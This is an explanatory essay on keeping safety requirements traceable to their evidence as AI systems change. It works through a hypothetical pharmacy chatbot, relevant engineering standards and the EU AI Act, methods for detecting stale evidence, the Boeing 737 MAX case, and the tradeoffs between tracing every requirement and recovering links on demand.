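# Keeping safety requirements traceable as AI systems and their documents change

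## What trace links are and how they fail

In software and systems engineering, requirements traceability is the practice of recording, for each requirement, where it came from, which part of the system should meet it and which tests check that it does. Engineers were already discussing the idea at the 1968 NATO conference on software engineering. Rempel's doctoral thesis, *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (2016), lists safety guidelines for aircraft, spacecraft, cars, railways and medical devices that demand or recommend traceability.

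The usual definition of traceability comes from Gotel and Finkelstein, who in 1994 called it "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards to the design, the tests and eventually the system in use, and backwards to whatever prompted the requirement. Their definition, which Rempel quotes in full, also covers refinement of the system after release. *Requirements traceability state-of-the-art*, a systematic review by Torkar, Gorschek and colleagues of research from 1997 to 2007, describes a further distinction that Gotel and Finkelstein made. Tracing before the specification connects a requirement to the people, rules and documents behind it, while tracing after the specification connects it to the things that fulfil it.

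### One requirement and its links

Suppose a pharmacy offers its customers a medicines assistant, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Such a model is an AI system that has learned how to write replies from a great deal of text. The pharmacy did not train the model but steers it with a system prompt, a page or two of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The pharmacy has also written 40 safety requirements for the assistant. One of them, R7, forbids the assistant from giving a dose for a child without asking the child's weight. Four records connect R7 to the pharmacy's other files.

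| From | To | Meaning of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: a child takes an overdose because nobody checked the weight | R7 | R7 reduces this hazard |
| R7 | Clause 12 of the system prompt: "Before giving any dose for a child, ask the child's weight" | Clause 12 is there to meet R7 |
| R7 | Test set T7: 300 questions from parents who do not mention a weight | T7 checks R7 |
| T7 | Result: 300 passes on configuration C1 | Testers got this result when they ran T7 on C1 |

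Every item in the first two columns is an artefact, the field's word for anything a link can join. A configuration is the exact combination in use: model version, system prompt, tools, filters and settings. A trace link is the record that joins two artefacts. *Glossary of Traceability Terms* (Gotel, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2012) gives each link a source and a target, and often a type such as "implements" or "tests". People can follow a link in either direction, from R7 to T7 or back. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, reviewers can catch requirements that nobody implemented or tested by working down from the requirements, and features that nobody asked for by working up from the finished system. For example, if clause 13 of the prompt told the assistant to recommend the pharmacy's own brand, and no link led from it to any requirement, a reviewer should ask why the clause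 was included.

Links also form chains, because the target of one can be the source of the next. The pharmacy's claim to have dealt with the overdose hazard depends on three links, from the hazard to R7, from R7 to T7 and from T7 to the result, and a fault in any of them breaks the chain. If each link had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right only 73% of the time.

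Clause 12 is linked to that chain but is not one of its steps. The link gives less assurance than a link to ordinary code could, because a sentence in a prompt only makes the model more likely to ask for the weight. A programmer could write a dose calculator that cannot run until the weight field holds a number.

A traceability matrix is a table of all the trace links between two sets of artefacts. The pharmacy's matrix has a row for each of its 40 requirements and a column for each of its 25 test sets, which makes 1,000 cells. A mark where row R7 meets column T7 shows that the two are linked. Most cells in such a table are correctly empty. *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability* (Guo, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2024) cites a NASA dataset, often used as a benchmark, that has 235 high-level requirements, 220 low-level ones and 361 true links between them. A matrix of that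 dataset would have marks in about 0.7% of its 51,700 cells.

The matrix is an index to a larger document, the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rempel says the argument must show that the developers found all the safety risks and show exactly how they mitigated each one. The pharmacy's stated use might be advising adults on over-the-counter medicines for themselves and their children. The chain through R7 would then be one of several dozen parts of the argument.

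### Missing, wrong and stale links

A link is missing when a relation exists but nobody recorded it. For example, the engineer who wrote clause 12 may have had R7 in mind but never entered the link. Nothing goes wrong at first, because the assistant asks for weights and T7 passes. Months later, a colleague who wants a shorter prompt looks up which requirements depend on clause 12, finds none, and deletes the clause.

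Missing links are hard to spot in a matrix because an empty cell may mean either that two artefacts are unrelated, which is the normal case, or that somebody forgot to record a relation. An entirely empty row may mean that the pharmacy never wrote a test for that requirement, which is a worse problem and one that better record-keeping won't fix. A script can list every requirement with no link to any test set, but it won't detect a requirement that has one link and needs three. People can't always fill the gaps later, either. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), a report from one company, found that in most cases nobody could reconstruct the missing links from the artefacts that remained.

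Some links are wrong when they are first recorded. Suppose T7 had consisted of 300 questions about children's doses in which the parent always states the weight. Linking T7 to R7 would then be a mistake, because the questions would cover the right subject and the assistant would pass every time, but none of them could expose a breach of R7. Software that proposes links is prone to the same mistake, since many of the older methods Guo and colleagues describe rely on how much vocabulary two texts share, and R7 and these questions would share nearly all of it. Rempel uses "wrong" more narrowly, for a direct link where the project's plan calls for a chain. A link from the overdose hazard to a test result that skips R7 would be wrong in that sense even if the test were good.

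A stale link was correct until somebody changed an artefact at one end without updating the link. Gotel and colleagues call such a link obsolete, and they call a link that may no longer be valid "suspect". Their term for the gradual breakdown of a project's links is traceability decay. Zaytsev, in *Taxonomy of Inconsistency Patterns in Multi-View Modelling*, attributes the problem to artefacts that evolve without matching upkeep, the work of correcting links after a change. Guo and colleagues give an ordinary example, in which engineers split a large requirement in two and the tests for the part that moved should then link to the new requirement. If the pharmacy moved infants under three months from R7 to a stricter rule of their own, some of the questions in T7 would belong to the new rule, and the old link would overstate what T7 covers.

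A stale link is easier to notice when its target has been deleted than when it has been rewritten. If an editor deletes clause 12, the link from R7 leads nowhere, and a script that looks up every target overnight will report it by morning. But if the editor rewrites clause 12 as "If a parent seems unsure about a dose, ask the child's weight," the clause keeps its number and subject, so the script finds it and reports nothing. A parent who sounds confident can now get a dose without being asked the child's weight. T7 could change in the same way if a tester added the children's weights to its questions to make them more natural.

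Finding a link's target is easy to automate, but judging what the target means is not. IBM's *Viewing and changing link validity status in ELM projects*, a manual page for its engineering software, defines a link as valid when the contents of both artefacts satisfy the link's meaning. The software marks new or unassessed links as suspect, and a person then has to read the artefacts at both ends. For regulated industries, IBM's *Link validity* recommends listing the links whose status nobody has yet set.

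Software can narrow the search by comparing each artefact's current text with its text when a person last confirmed the link. This would flag the rewriting of clause 12, but also every corrected comma, and reviewers who get dozens of harmless alerts may stop reading them. The alerts also depend on how specific each link is. If the pharmacy had linked R7 to the whole system prompt, any edit to the prompt would trigger an alert. A link to clause 12 alone would trigger fewer alerts, but none if somebody added a clause 30 that contradicted clause 12.

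The link from T7 to its result ages differently. When the pharmacy moves to a new model version, neither T7 nor its result on C1 changes, so strictly the link is not stale. The result is still true of C1, but the pharmacy can no longer use it, without further argument, as evidence about the assistant its customers are using. A matrix that records results without their configurations hides this problem.

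### Scoring proposed links

Where links are missing, developers can try to infer them from the artefacts after the fact, usually with software. This is link recovery. The software's proposals are candidate links until a person accepts or rejects them. Researchers score such software against an answer set, a list of true links that experts usually prepare before the experiment, and they start from two ratios:

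Precision (P) = right links proposed ÷ all links proposed

Recall (R) = right links proposed ÷ all right links in the answer set

Suppose the pharmacy's matrix of 1,000 cells should contain 60 links. One tool proposes 80 links, of which 48 are right, so its precision is 48/80 = 0.60 and its recall is 48/60 = 0.80. Another proposes 45, of which 36 are right, so its precision is 36/45 = 0.80 and its recall is 36/60 = 0.60. Simple accuracy would not help us choose between them, because a tool that proposed no links would still be right about 940 of the 1,000 cells.

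To combine the two ratios, researchers use an F-score. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) gives the general form:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

The number β sets how heavily recall counts. With β = 1 precision and recall count equally, and both tools score 0.69. Work on tracing commonly sets β = 2, which *Enhancing Automated Software Traceability by Transfer Learning from Open-World Data* (2022) writes out as:

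F2 = 5 × P × R ÷ (4 × P + R)

The generous tool now scores 2.4/3.2 = 0.75 and the cautious one 2.4/3.8 = 0.63.

*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability* argues for favouring recall mostly because it saves the reviewer work. The generous tool's 32 false candidates are all in a list of 80, where a person can strike them out, while the 12 links it missed could be anywhere in the other 920 cells. This is persuasive as long as somebody reviews the list, but F2 is the same whether or not anyone does. If the pharmacy accepted all 80 candidates unread, 32 cells would be wrongly marked, and a requirement could look tested when it was not. In a safety case, that may well be worse than a gap, which could at least prompt someone to ask about it.

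Guo and colleagues also point out that precision and recall describe only one version of the artefacts and links at a time. This matters for stale links because a tool could lose ten correct links after the prompt is revised, find ten other correct ones, and still score the same.

### What a clean test run shows

Even if every link is correct, 300 passes out of 300 on T7 cannot prove that the failure rate for R7 is zero. They do give an upper limit through a rule of thumb called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If *n* independent trials show no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For T7, that limit is 3/300, or 1%.

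The derivation is short. If the assistant breaks R7 with probability *p* on each question, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The ceiling is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples above 30. In the pharmacy's case, an assistant that skipped the weight question one time in a hundred would still complete a run of 300 without skipping it about one time in twenty. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 raises the confidence level from 95% to 99% and the upper limit to about 4.6/*n*.

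Whether 1% is low enough depends on traffic. If customers ask 10,000 questions a month about children's doses, T7's clean run is compatible with as many as 100 breaches of R7 a month. Lowering the ceiling to one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean trials. The same arithmetic applies in medicine. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients, enough to put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none appeared. The rule covers only test runs without failures, and a single breach in 300 questions raises the ceiling to about 1.6%.

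Independence is the condition that AI test sets most easily break. If the testers wrote 30 questions and had software reword each of them ten ways, the 300 trials may carry little more information than 30, and the ceiling could be nearer 10%. The questions also have to resemble what parents really ask, or the ceiling applies to a different population of questions. A person or program also has to recognise each breach when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a report of zero events. If the pharmacy's grading software catches only half of the breaches, 300 recorded passes support a ceiling of 2%.

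## The case for keeping every safety requirement linked to its evidence

Passing T7 helps the pharmacy only if somebody can show that T7 tests R7 and that customers use the configuration that was tested. Many safety engineers conclude that developers should record such links for every safety requirement and correct them after every change. With complete links, a reviewer can confirm that every requirement has evidence and every component has a reason to be there, and anyone who changes the system can find the evidence that the change puts in doubt.

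Every requirement needs a link to its evidence because a safety case makes a claim about all of a system's hazards, and a sample can't confirm such a claim. Suppose one of the pharmacy's 40 requirements has no test. An auditor who checks ten requirements at random will miss the untested one three times out of four. If the matrix lists every requirement, a script can find the empty row at once. The auditor still has to judge whether the tests in the other 39 rows are any good, but can spend the whole visit doing that.

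Keeping safety requirements linked to their evidence matters even more when a system changes. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, point out that evidence can stop supporting a claim because it "reflects old development artefacts or old assumptions about operation". Developers traditionally look for such evidence by hand, either by rereading the whole safety case or by relying on someone's memory of what depends on what, which is lost when that person leaves.

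Links also help regulators, who have to check work they did not do. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), recommended that the FAA ensure Boeing manages all its requirements in a dedicated tool, so that authorities could "easily and independently review findings of compliance".

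Of traceability's benefits, finding components that have no reason to be there carries over least well to AI. A reviewer can ask why the pharmacy's prompt contains clause 13, but can't usefully ask the same about one of the billions of numbers inside the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, accept that models acquire capabilities nobody specified, so developers may be unable to trace some safety-relevant behaviour back to a design decision. They still want developers to maintain traceability across versions, because a changing system keeps invalidating its evidence.

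### What the standards and the AI Act ask for

Three engineering standards ask developers to trace requirements in both directions. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant when pressure rises. It sorts safety functions into four levels by how much safety depends on them. It recommends forward and backward tracing for software at the lower two levels and highly recommends both at the upper two, where a developer who omits them should explain why.

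ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, is more specific. Developers must link each safety requirement to its source, to the lower-level requirement or design element that implements it, and to the specification of the check that verifies it. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires links from system requirements through two levels of software requirements to the source code, and from requirements through test cases and test procedures all the way to test results. Less critical software needs fewer of these links. An engineer who follows the links backwards may find code that no requirement explains, and must then justify it or remove it.

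Under a rule like DO-178C's, the pharmacy would have to keep the link from T7 to its result as carefully as the link from R7 to T7. Regulated firms do not always do this, but the standards are clear that they should.

The European Union's AI Act is less direct. It places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, which include AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission's *Article 11*, an online copy of the Act's text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, contains the main documentation duty. A provider must write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and then keep it up to date. Smaller companies may supply it on a simplified form.

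The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents. They include:

- the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions
- the rationale and assumptions behind the key design choices
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- relevant changes that the provider has made over the system's lifetime

Trace links join these kinds of artefact, but neither Article 11 nor Annex IV mentions the links themselves. The closest provision requires documentation that demonstrates compliance clearly enough for authorities to assess it. A regulator could reasonably read that as calling for links, but those links would lead to the Act's own requirements. A provider might therefore satisfy the regulator without linking one of its own rules, such as R7, to the test for that rule.

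In Article 12 of the Act, "traceability" means being able to trace what a system did, whereas in the engineering standards it means being able to trace why the system was built that way and how anyone knows it works. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, to give "a level of traceability of the functioning" of the system. The logs should help people identify risky situations, notice substantial modifications (which can trigger a new assessment) and monitor the system in use.

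An investigator needs both the log and the links from requirements to evidence. Suppose a log showed that the pharmacy's assistant gave a child's dose at 14:02 without asking the child's weight. To find out why the pharmacy had thought this would not happen, the investigator would have to know which configuration was running then and follow the links from R7 to the evidence for it. Article 12 does not expressly require the log to identify the configuration. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems: the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

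Under Article 18, providers must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities until ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. If a product changes slowly, this is mainly a matter of storage, but a provider that revised its prompt every two weeks would go through about 260 configurations in ten years. The Act's wording leaves open whether providers must keep every superseded version of the documentation. However, a provider that kept only the latest version would struggle to describe the system's changes, as Annex IV requires.

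None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Finding out-of-date evidence

People required to keep documentation up to date still have to work out which parts are outdated. Jaradat and Graydon propose a way to do this for safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which boxes hold claims, circles hold evidence, and lines connect each claim to whatever supports it.

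The method starts with labelling claims and evidence. Wherever a claim refers to an artefact, such as a design document, the developers add the artefact's version number. They give each item of evidence its own version number and an input manifest, which lists the artefacts used to produce it and their versions at the time. They also record the development phase that produced the evidence and the clause of the safety standard, if any, that requires it.

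Software can then look for places where a safety case cites two versions of the same evidence, and compare every manifest with the current versions of the artefacts. When somebody reports that an artefact has changed, the software can also list all the evidence that relied on an older version.

The second check is the most important. The manifest lists artefacts and their versions, and the software flags the evidence if any of those artefacts now has a later version than the one listed. Here is how the check would treat three items in the pharmacy's safety case after an editor changes the system prompt from version 4 to version 5.

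| Evidence | Input manifest | Outcome of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Result of T7 | System prompt 4, T7 2, model 1 | Flagged |
| Pharmacist's review of the dose tables | Dose tables 6 | Not flagged |
| Estimate of monthly breaches of R7 | Result of T7 1, traffic figures 2 | Flagged only if the check also follows the inputs of the T7 result |

The last row needs an extension that Jaradat and Graydon describe. If the developers also record the inputs of each input, the software can trace the whole chain. Their example is a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures could combine to cause an accident. The fault tree is based on an analysis of individual failures, which is based on life tests of a component. A change to the component should cast doubt on the tests, the analysis and the fault tree.

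The main example is a system that estimates the fuel level in heavy road vehicles, where an empty tank is dangerous because the engine powers the steering and brakes. The software has five threads, which are tasks that take turns on one processor. An earlier analysis had shown that the threads could not get stuck in an endless loop of activity that achieves nothing. If an engineer removes one thread, moves its work into another, and updates the version number in the part of the safety case that describes what those threads do, they may not think of the endless-loop analysis, which is in a different part. The manifest for that analysis still lists the old design, so the check flags the analysis.

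In this example the engineer remembered to update one label, and the check caught the others. If nobody had updated any label, the software would have found nothing to compare. A version number also shows only that an artefact changed, so a person must still judge whether the change matters, as with IBM's suspect links. Jaradat and Graydon credit the idea to `make`, a tool programmers have long used to rebuild only the parts of a program whose inputs have changed. When they published, they had not yet implemented the method for safety cases or studied whether the checks were feasible or worthwhile.

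The method is harder to use with AI systems. In the fuel system, changing one component does not affect the evidence about unrelated components. But each of the pharmacy's 25 test sets runs on the whole assistant, so each result has the system prompt in its manifest, and correcting a comma in the prompt flags all 25. The flags would then show little more than that something had changed.

The pharmacy, however, can renew its evidence with far less effort than an aircraft maker can. If every test set has 300 questions, a full rerun takes 7,500 conversations, all automated. The manifest would still be worth keeping, if only to stop anyone from presenting last month's result as this month's. But a rerun can't show whether T7 is still the right test for R7, so somebody has to check that link separately.

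### Safety cases that change with the system

Version checks also depend on somebody knowing that a version has changed. Many companies build on another company's model, and Lee and colleagues note that the supplier may update it without notice. If that happened to the pharmacy, its manifests would still list model 1 and every check would pass.

One response is to monitor the system's behaviour as well as its version numbers. This idea is central to *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan and colleagues, which concerns the most capable general-purpose models. Lee and colleagues describe its proposal as a management system that revises a safety case semi-automatically over time. Developers link claims in the safety case to live measurements called safety performance indicators. For R7, the indicator might be the share of real conversations about children's doses in which the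 assistant gives a dose without asking the child's weight. If that share rose, developers would review the claim even though no recorded artefact had changed.

Lee and colleagues include the same kind of indicator in their continuous-evolution pattern, a reusable outline for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Developers show that the update went through a formal change procedure, that they can reverse it, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and that the indicators stay within limits they set in advance. An audit trail records who revalidated and approved the revised safety case. All the evidence needs timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions.

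Jaradat and Graydon's method ends once it has flagged the old evidence. The pattern usefully adds a description of what should replace that evidence. It also gives developers a reason to keep the old results, since they need them for the comparison.

The comparison is weak because the pattern requires "no statistically significant degradation", and a small test can easily miss a real decline. Suppose the old version of the pharmacy's assistant passed all 300 questions in T7 and the new one fails five. A standard significance test (Fisher's exact test, two-sided) gives a *p*-value of about 0.06, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The pharmacy could truthfully report no significant degradation, but if the new failure rate held across 10,000 questions a month, the assistant would break R7 about 167 times.

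Elsewhere in the same work, Lee and colleagues use a better rule for comparing a system with a human process. The developers first declare how much worse the system may be, and then have to show that the difference is smaller than that. The same rule would put the burden of proof for an update on whoever wants to release it.

Lee and colleagues report no trial of either proposal on a live system. They say the demonstration of dynamic safety cases used a template for cyber risks. Their own case study involved a real government pilot, in which an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for public contracts. However, it used 200 synthetic bids and tested their human-comparison pattern, not the one for continuous evolution. The pairs with an AI reviewer were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases and the all-human pairs in 3.0%, a difference of less than half a bid.

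They also expect dynamic safety cases to be hard to run at scale. Live data could overwhelm reviewers, and revising the structure of an argument automatically is much harder than updating a number in it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also lists when and how to update a safety case after deployment as an open research question. For now, the best evidence about what happens when a safety case is not updated as its system changes comes from older industries.

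### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017, the FAA certified the 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s. Boeing gave it software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could lower the nose without pilot input by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing originally needed MCAS to make the aircraft handle acceptably in certain high-speed manoeuvres, and a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it.

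During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. According to a US government inspector's report that AIN (2020) covered, Boeing significantly increased the system's ability to lower the nose.

JATR could trace the changes because Boeing had labelled each version of the requirements with a letter. Revision C contained only high-speed values, and Boeing had analysed how that version of MCAS could fail. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing never updated the system safety assessment beyond Revision C, and JATR saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software for later revisions. The certification plans did not describe the low-speed function either.

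Two of the aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. On both flights, MCAS had activated and the stabiliser had ended up far out of position.

JATR found gaps in Boeing's process that better trace links would have filled. "Not all requirements are traceable," the team wrote. Boeing kept its assumptions on separate coordination sheets instead of in its requirements database, and JATR saw no obvious way for engineers to learn that a design change had made an assumption invalid. One such assumption concerned how pilots would respond to a faulty reading from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had carried it over from earlier aircraft without formally validating it, and JATR found that the introduction of MCAS had invalidated it under certain conditions.

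Jaradat and Graydon's second check would have caught the outdated safety assessment. Its manifest would have listed Revision C, and the software would have raised a flag when Revision D appeared and again at Revision E. But the flag might not have changed anything. Boeing had considered whether the low-speed values called for a new assessment and decided they did not, because it regarded high speed as the critical case. An engineer could have entered that reason and closed the flag.

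The reason would more likely have helped if someone outside the team had read it and disagreed. According to AIN, FAA flight test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers said they did not. JATR believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Linking the changed requirement to the safety assessment, and the assessment to the certification plan, might have alerted those engineers to the change. That would still have depended on who received the alert, because the FAA had at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to a unit of Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf.

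Links might also have helped the pilots. Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual around the time of Revision D, and no formal process ensured that all the relevant specialists agreed. If that passage had been linked to the hazard of unwanted activation, whoever deleted it would at least have had to address the hazard.

Other faults would have remained even with perfect record-keeping. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) listed several safety issues, including the use of a single angle sensor, MCAS's ability to issue repeated commands, and the amount of stabiliser movement it could order. JATR noted that MCAS lacked protections such as comparing several sensors. These were design choices, and Boeing could have traced each one from requirement to test.

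Boeing's assumption about reaction times shows the same limit. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. JATR found no studies to support those times, and it cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer. If a pilot needed eight seconds, the stabiliser would move twice as far. Boeing could have kept a complete and current link from the hazard to the four-second assumption, and the assumption would still have been wrong.

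Traceability cannot cover hazards that nobody has thought of. JATR concluded that the design process had not identified all the hazards of MCAS, and that testing and certification had missed the accident scenarios. A traceability matrix would not reveal such a gap, because it has no row for an unidentified hazard. HSToday, reporting a later finding by the same government inspectors, wrote that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that this had still resulted in a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

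The case therefore supports a narrower claim than the one at the start of this section. Links would have made the outdated assessment harder to overlook and easier for an outsider to challenge, but the outcome would still have depended on somebody making the challenge and having the authority to act on it. Boeing also had about a year between Revision D, in early 2016, and certification to check whether the assessment still held. A team that revises its prompt every two weeks would have to make that check about 25 times a year.

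## The case for keeping few links and recovering others when needed

Checking about 25 times a year whether every piece of evidence still holds is a lot of work, and much of it may be wasted. Finkelstein, who co-wrote the usual definition of traceability, writes in his foreword to the handbook *Software and Systems Traceability* (edited by Cleland-Huang, Gotel and Zisman, 2012) that developers later need only a few of their links to support a change, and that it is hard to predict which.

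Even an unused link needs correcting when an artefact changes, and leaving it out of date may be worse than never having made it. Schlathölter (2026) argues in *ReqToCode* that stale links do harm when they mislead developers about how a system is built.

Two proposals address this problem. Value-based tracing keeps detailed links only for the requirements that matter most. Recovery on demand keeps almost no links and uses software to infer others when a change or an audit requires them.

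### Ranking requirements by value and risk

Heindl and Biffl published a case study of value-based tracing in 2005. According to Ingram and Riddle's chapter in Cleland-Huang and colleagues' handbook, each requirement had one of three priorities, which determined how finely the developers traced it. They linked top-priority requirements to individual methods (small named blocks of code) and the others only to classes (groups of methods) or packages (groups of classes). The coarser links often lost little precision, because some classes contained only a few methods.

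The pharmacy could rank its requirements in the same way.

| Requirement | Rank | Linked to | When somebody checks the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| R7: ask a child's weight before giving a dose | High | Clause 12 and T7 | After every change to either |
| R22: give the correct opening hours for each branch | Medium | The section of the prompt about branches | Twice a year |
| R31: use a warm, reassuring tone | Low | The pharmacy's style guide | When somebody asks |

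R31 still has a link, though a vague one. Egyed, Grünbacher and colleagues (2007) concluded from three case studies that developers need broad coverage when they create links but can tolerate imprecision. A script could therefore still find any requirement with no links, and this ability was one of the main arguments for tracing everything.

Ingram and Riddle list several ways to rank requirements, including asking the users and calculating risk as the probability that a requirement will change multiplied by the business impact. The risk formula would work badly for the pharmacy. If R7 has a 10% chance of changing this year and an impact of 5 on a five-point scale, while R31 has a 90% chance and an impact of 1, R7 scores 0.5 and R31 scores 0.9. The pharmacy would then trace tone of voice (R31) more carefully than protection against overdoses (R7). The formula is also based on changes to the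 wrong artefact. R7 could stay the same for years while the prompt and the model, which determine whether the assistant meets it, change every few weeks.

Ranking requirements by the worst result of a failure would be safer. Ingram and Riddle describe a scale with five levels, from loss of life, through three sizes of financial loss, to slight inconvenience. R7 belongs at the top, no matter how rarely it changes.

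Mixing fine and coarse links can make the right test harder to find. People often reach a test through an intermediate artefact, and one coarse link on the route can add many irrelevant results. If the pharmacy linked R7 to the whole dosing section of its prompt, and that section to eight test sets, anyone looking for R7's tests would get all eight and have to pick out T7. Ingram and Riddle warn of the same problem when many requirements and many components share a single design decision.

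Developers can also start with coarse links and refine them later. In *An Initial Tracing Activity Model to Balance Tracing Agility and Formalism*, Heindl and Biffl examined this option for an Austrian bank's system for managing missed loan repayments, which had 124 requirements and 700 test cases. Testers would link each requirement to a package of test cases, and identify the individual cases only when somebody asked for a change. Heindl and Biffl estimated that this would take 395 hours, compared with 523 for linking every test case in advance, but would cause the longest delay because testers would do part of the tracing after the change was requested.

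They suggest creating detailed links in advance for parts of a system that need quick feedback, and using just-in-time tracing for parts that change often. R7 fits both descriptions. The prompt changes every two weeks, but if a parent reported an overdose, the pharmacy would want to know within the hour which clause and which test were involved. R7 should probably have detailed links in advance, because the pharmacy would need the answer quickly and can't choose when.

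### Inferring links on demand

Cleland-Huang's chapter in the handbook, on projects that work in short cycles with little documentation, describes just-in-time tracing. In her example, a developer has to make a health system display drug interactions whenever somebody places a new order, but doesn't know which code that will affect. A tool ranks the classes by similarity to the request. The developer looks through the most likely ones, adds or removes search words, and makes the change. Because the links aren't stored, they don't have to be corrected later.

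Much of the saving in work comes from asking narrow questions. To find the test sets that a change to R7 might affect, somebody would have to judge only the 25 pairs of artefacts in one row of the pharmacy's matrix, rather than all 1,000.

According to *R2Code* (2026), tools that use language models commonly work in two steps, retrieval and classification. In retrieval, the software may turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then pick the few artefacts whose lists are closest to the requirement's. In classification, a language model takes the requirement and those candidates and classifies each possible link as present or absent, sometimes giving reasons.

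Classification can't recover a relevant artefact that retrieval leaves out. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* illustrates this with a benchmark tourism system. In one use case, a tourist leaves feedback about a site. The system checks that the tourist has not already done so, validates and stores the feedback, and adds the site to a list of places visited. The answer set links this use case to six code files, but existing tools find only the two whose vocabulary is close to the description.

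The pharmacy's prompt could contain the same problem. Clause 3, for example, might read "Assume customers are asking about themselves unless they say otherwise." This could lead the assistant to quote an adult dose to a parent asking on behalf of a child, so anyone changing R7 ought to read it. But the clause does not mention children, weights or doses, so retrieval might well miss it. Even if retrieval found it, a model that judged clauses 3 and 12 separately might not detect how they interact.

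Newer language models can read much more text at once, so *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability* also tests a method without retrieval. A model receives one requirement and the entire codebase, then lists the files it judges to be linked. This finds more of the true links (about 81% on average), but fewer than one in five of the proposed links are correct. In another version, one model argues for links, a second argues against them and a third decides.

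The pharmacy could do without retrieval, because its whole prompt is only a page or two. The prompt and the requirements are also both in ordinary English, so they should be easier to match than a requirement and a piece of code. But none of these methods could link R7 to particular numbers inside the model, because there is no text there to compare.

Another way to recover links is to watch the program run. Heindl and Biffl describe Egyed's technique, which runs a program through important scenarios and infers links from the log. Egyed and Grünbacher demonstrated automatic link generation on a video-on-demand system. This would not help with a prompt, because the model receives all the clauses with every question, so a log of what it received would link R7 to every clause.

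Some tools start from a proposed change. In *DRILS* (2026), language-model agents suggest sets of requirements that a change request would affect, and another model judges them to keep the selection varied. In a simple example from *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025), a change concerning certain reference documents affects every requirement that mentions them. If the pharmacy replaced its children's dosing guide, a text search could find the requirements that name the guide, but a language model would be more useful for finding those that depend on it without naming it.

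### Whether anyone can choose the right links in advance

Finkelstein's remark counts against ranking as well as for it. If developers can't predict which links they will need, they can't know which ones to keep. Supporters of value-based tracing accept this. Egyed and colleagues write in *Value-Based Requirements Traceability* (2007) that developers typically don't know the long-term uses of links when they create them. Their approach therefore supports later refinement, in case the original judgement of value changes.

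That answer depends on somebody noticing that a requirement has become more important. Suppose a new model version follows R31 more literally than the old one and begins to reassure parents whose children have taken a double dose. R31 is now a safety requirement, but it is linked only to a style guide. The pharmacy has no record of which clauses produce the reassuring tone or whether any test checks for false reassurance. Boeing made a similar mistake when it treated high speed as the critical case for MCAS and did not reassess the low-speed values.

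A wrong ranking does less harm when recovering links takes little effort, since software could look for the clauses behind R31 as soon as somebody asked. But the pharmacy would have had no particular reason to ask until the first complaint.

Recovering links on demand also saves little if people keep asking for the same ones. Ingram and Riddle report Heindl and Biffl's conclusion that creating links only as needed is viable when requests are infrequent, the project is small and the developers know the system well. The pharmacy's project is small, but it needs R7's links at every release, and reviewing newly inferred links 25 times a year could easily take longer than keeping the old ones correct. Heindl and Biffl also observe that testers usually know which test cases a change is likely to affect, and that the project loses this knowledge of the system when they leave.

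Schlathölter correctly objects that recovery produces only candidate links and cannot guarantee completeness, but a matrix that people fill in by hand cannot guarantee it either. The comparison depends on how many links each method misses in practice.

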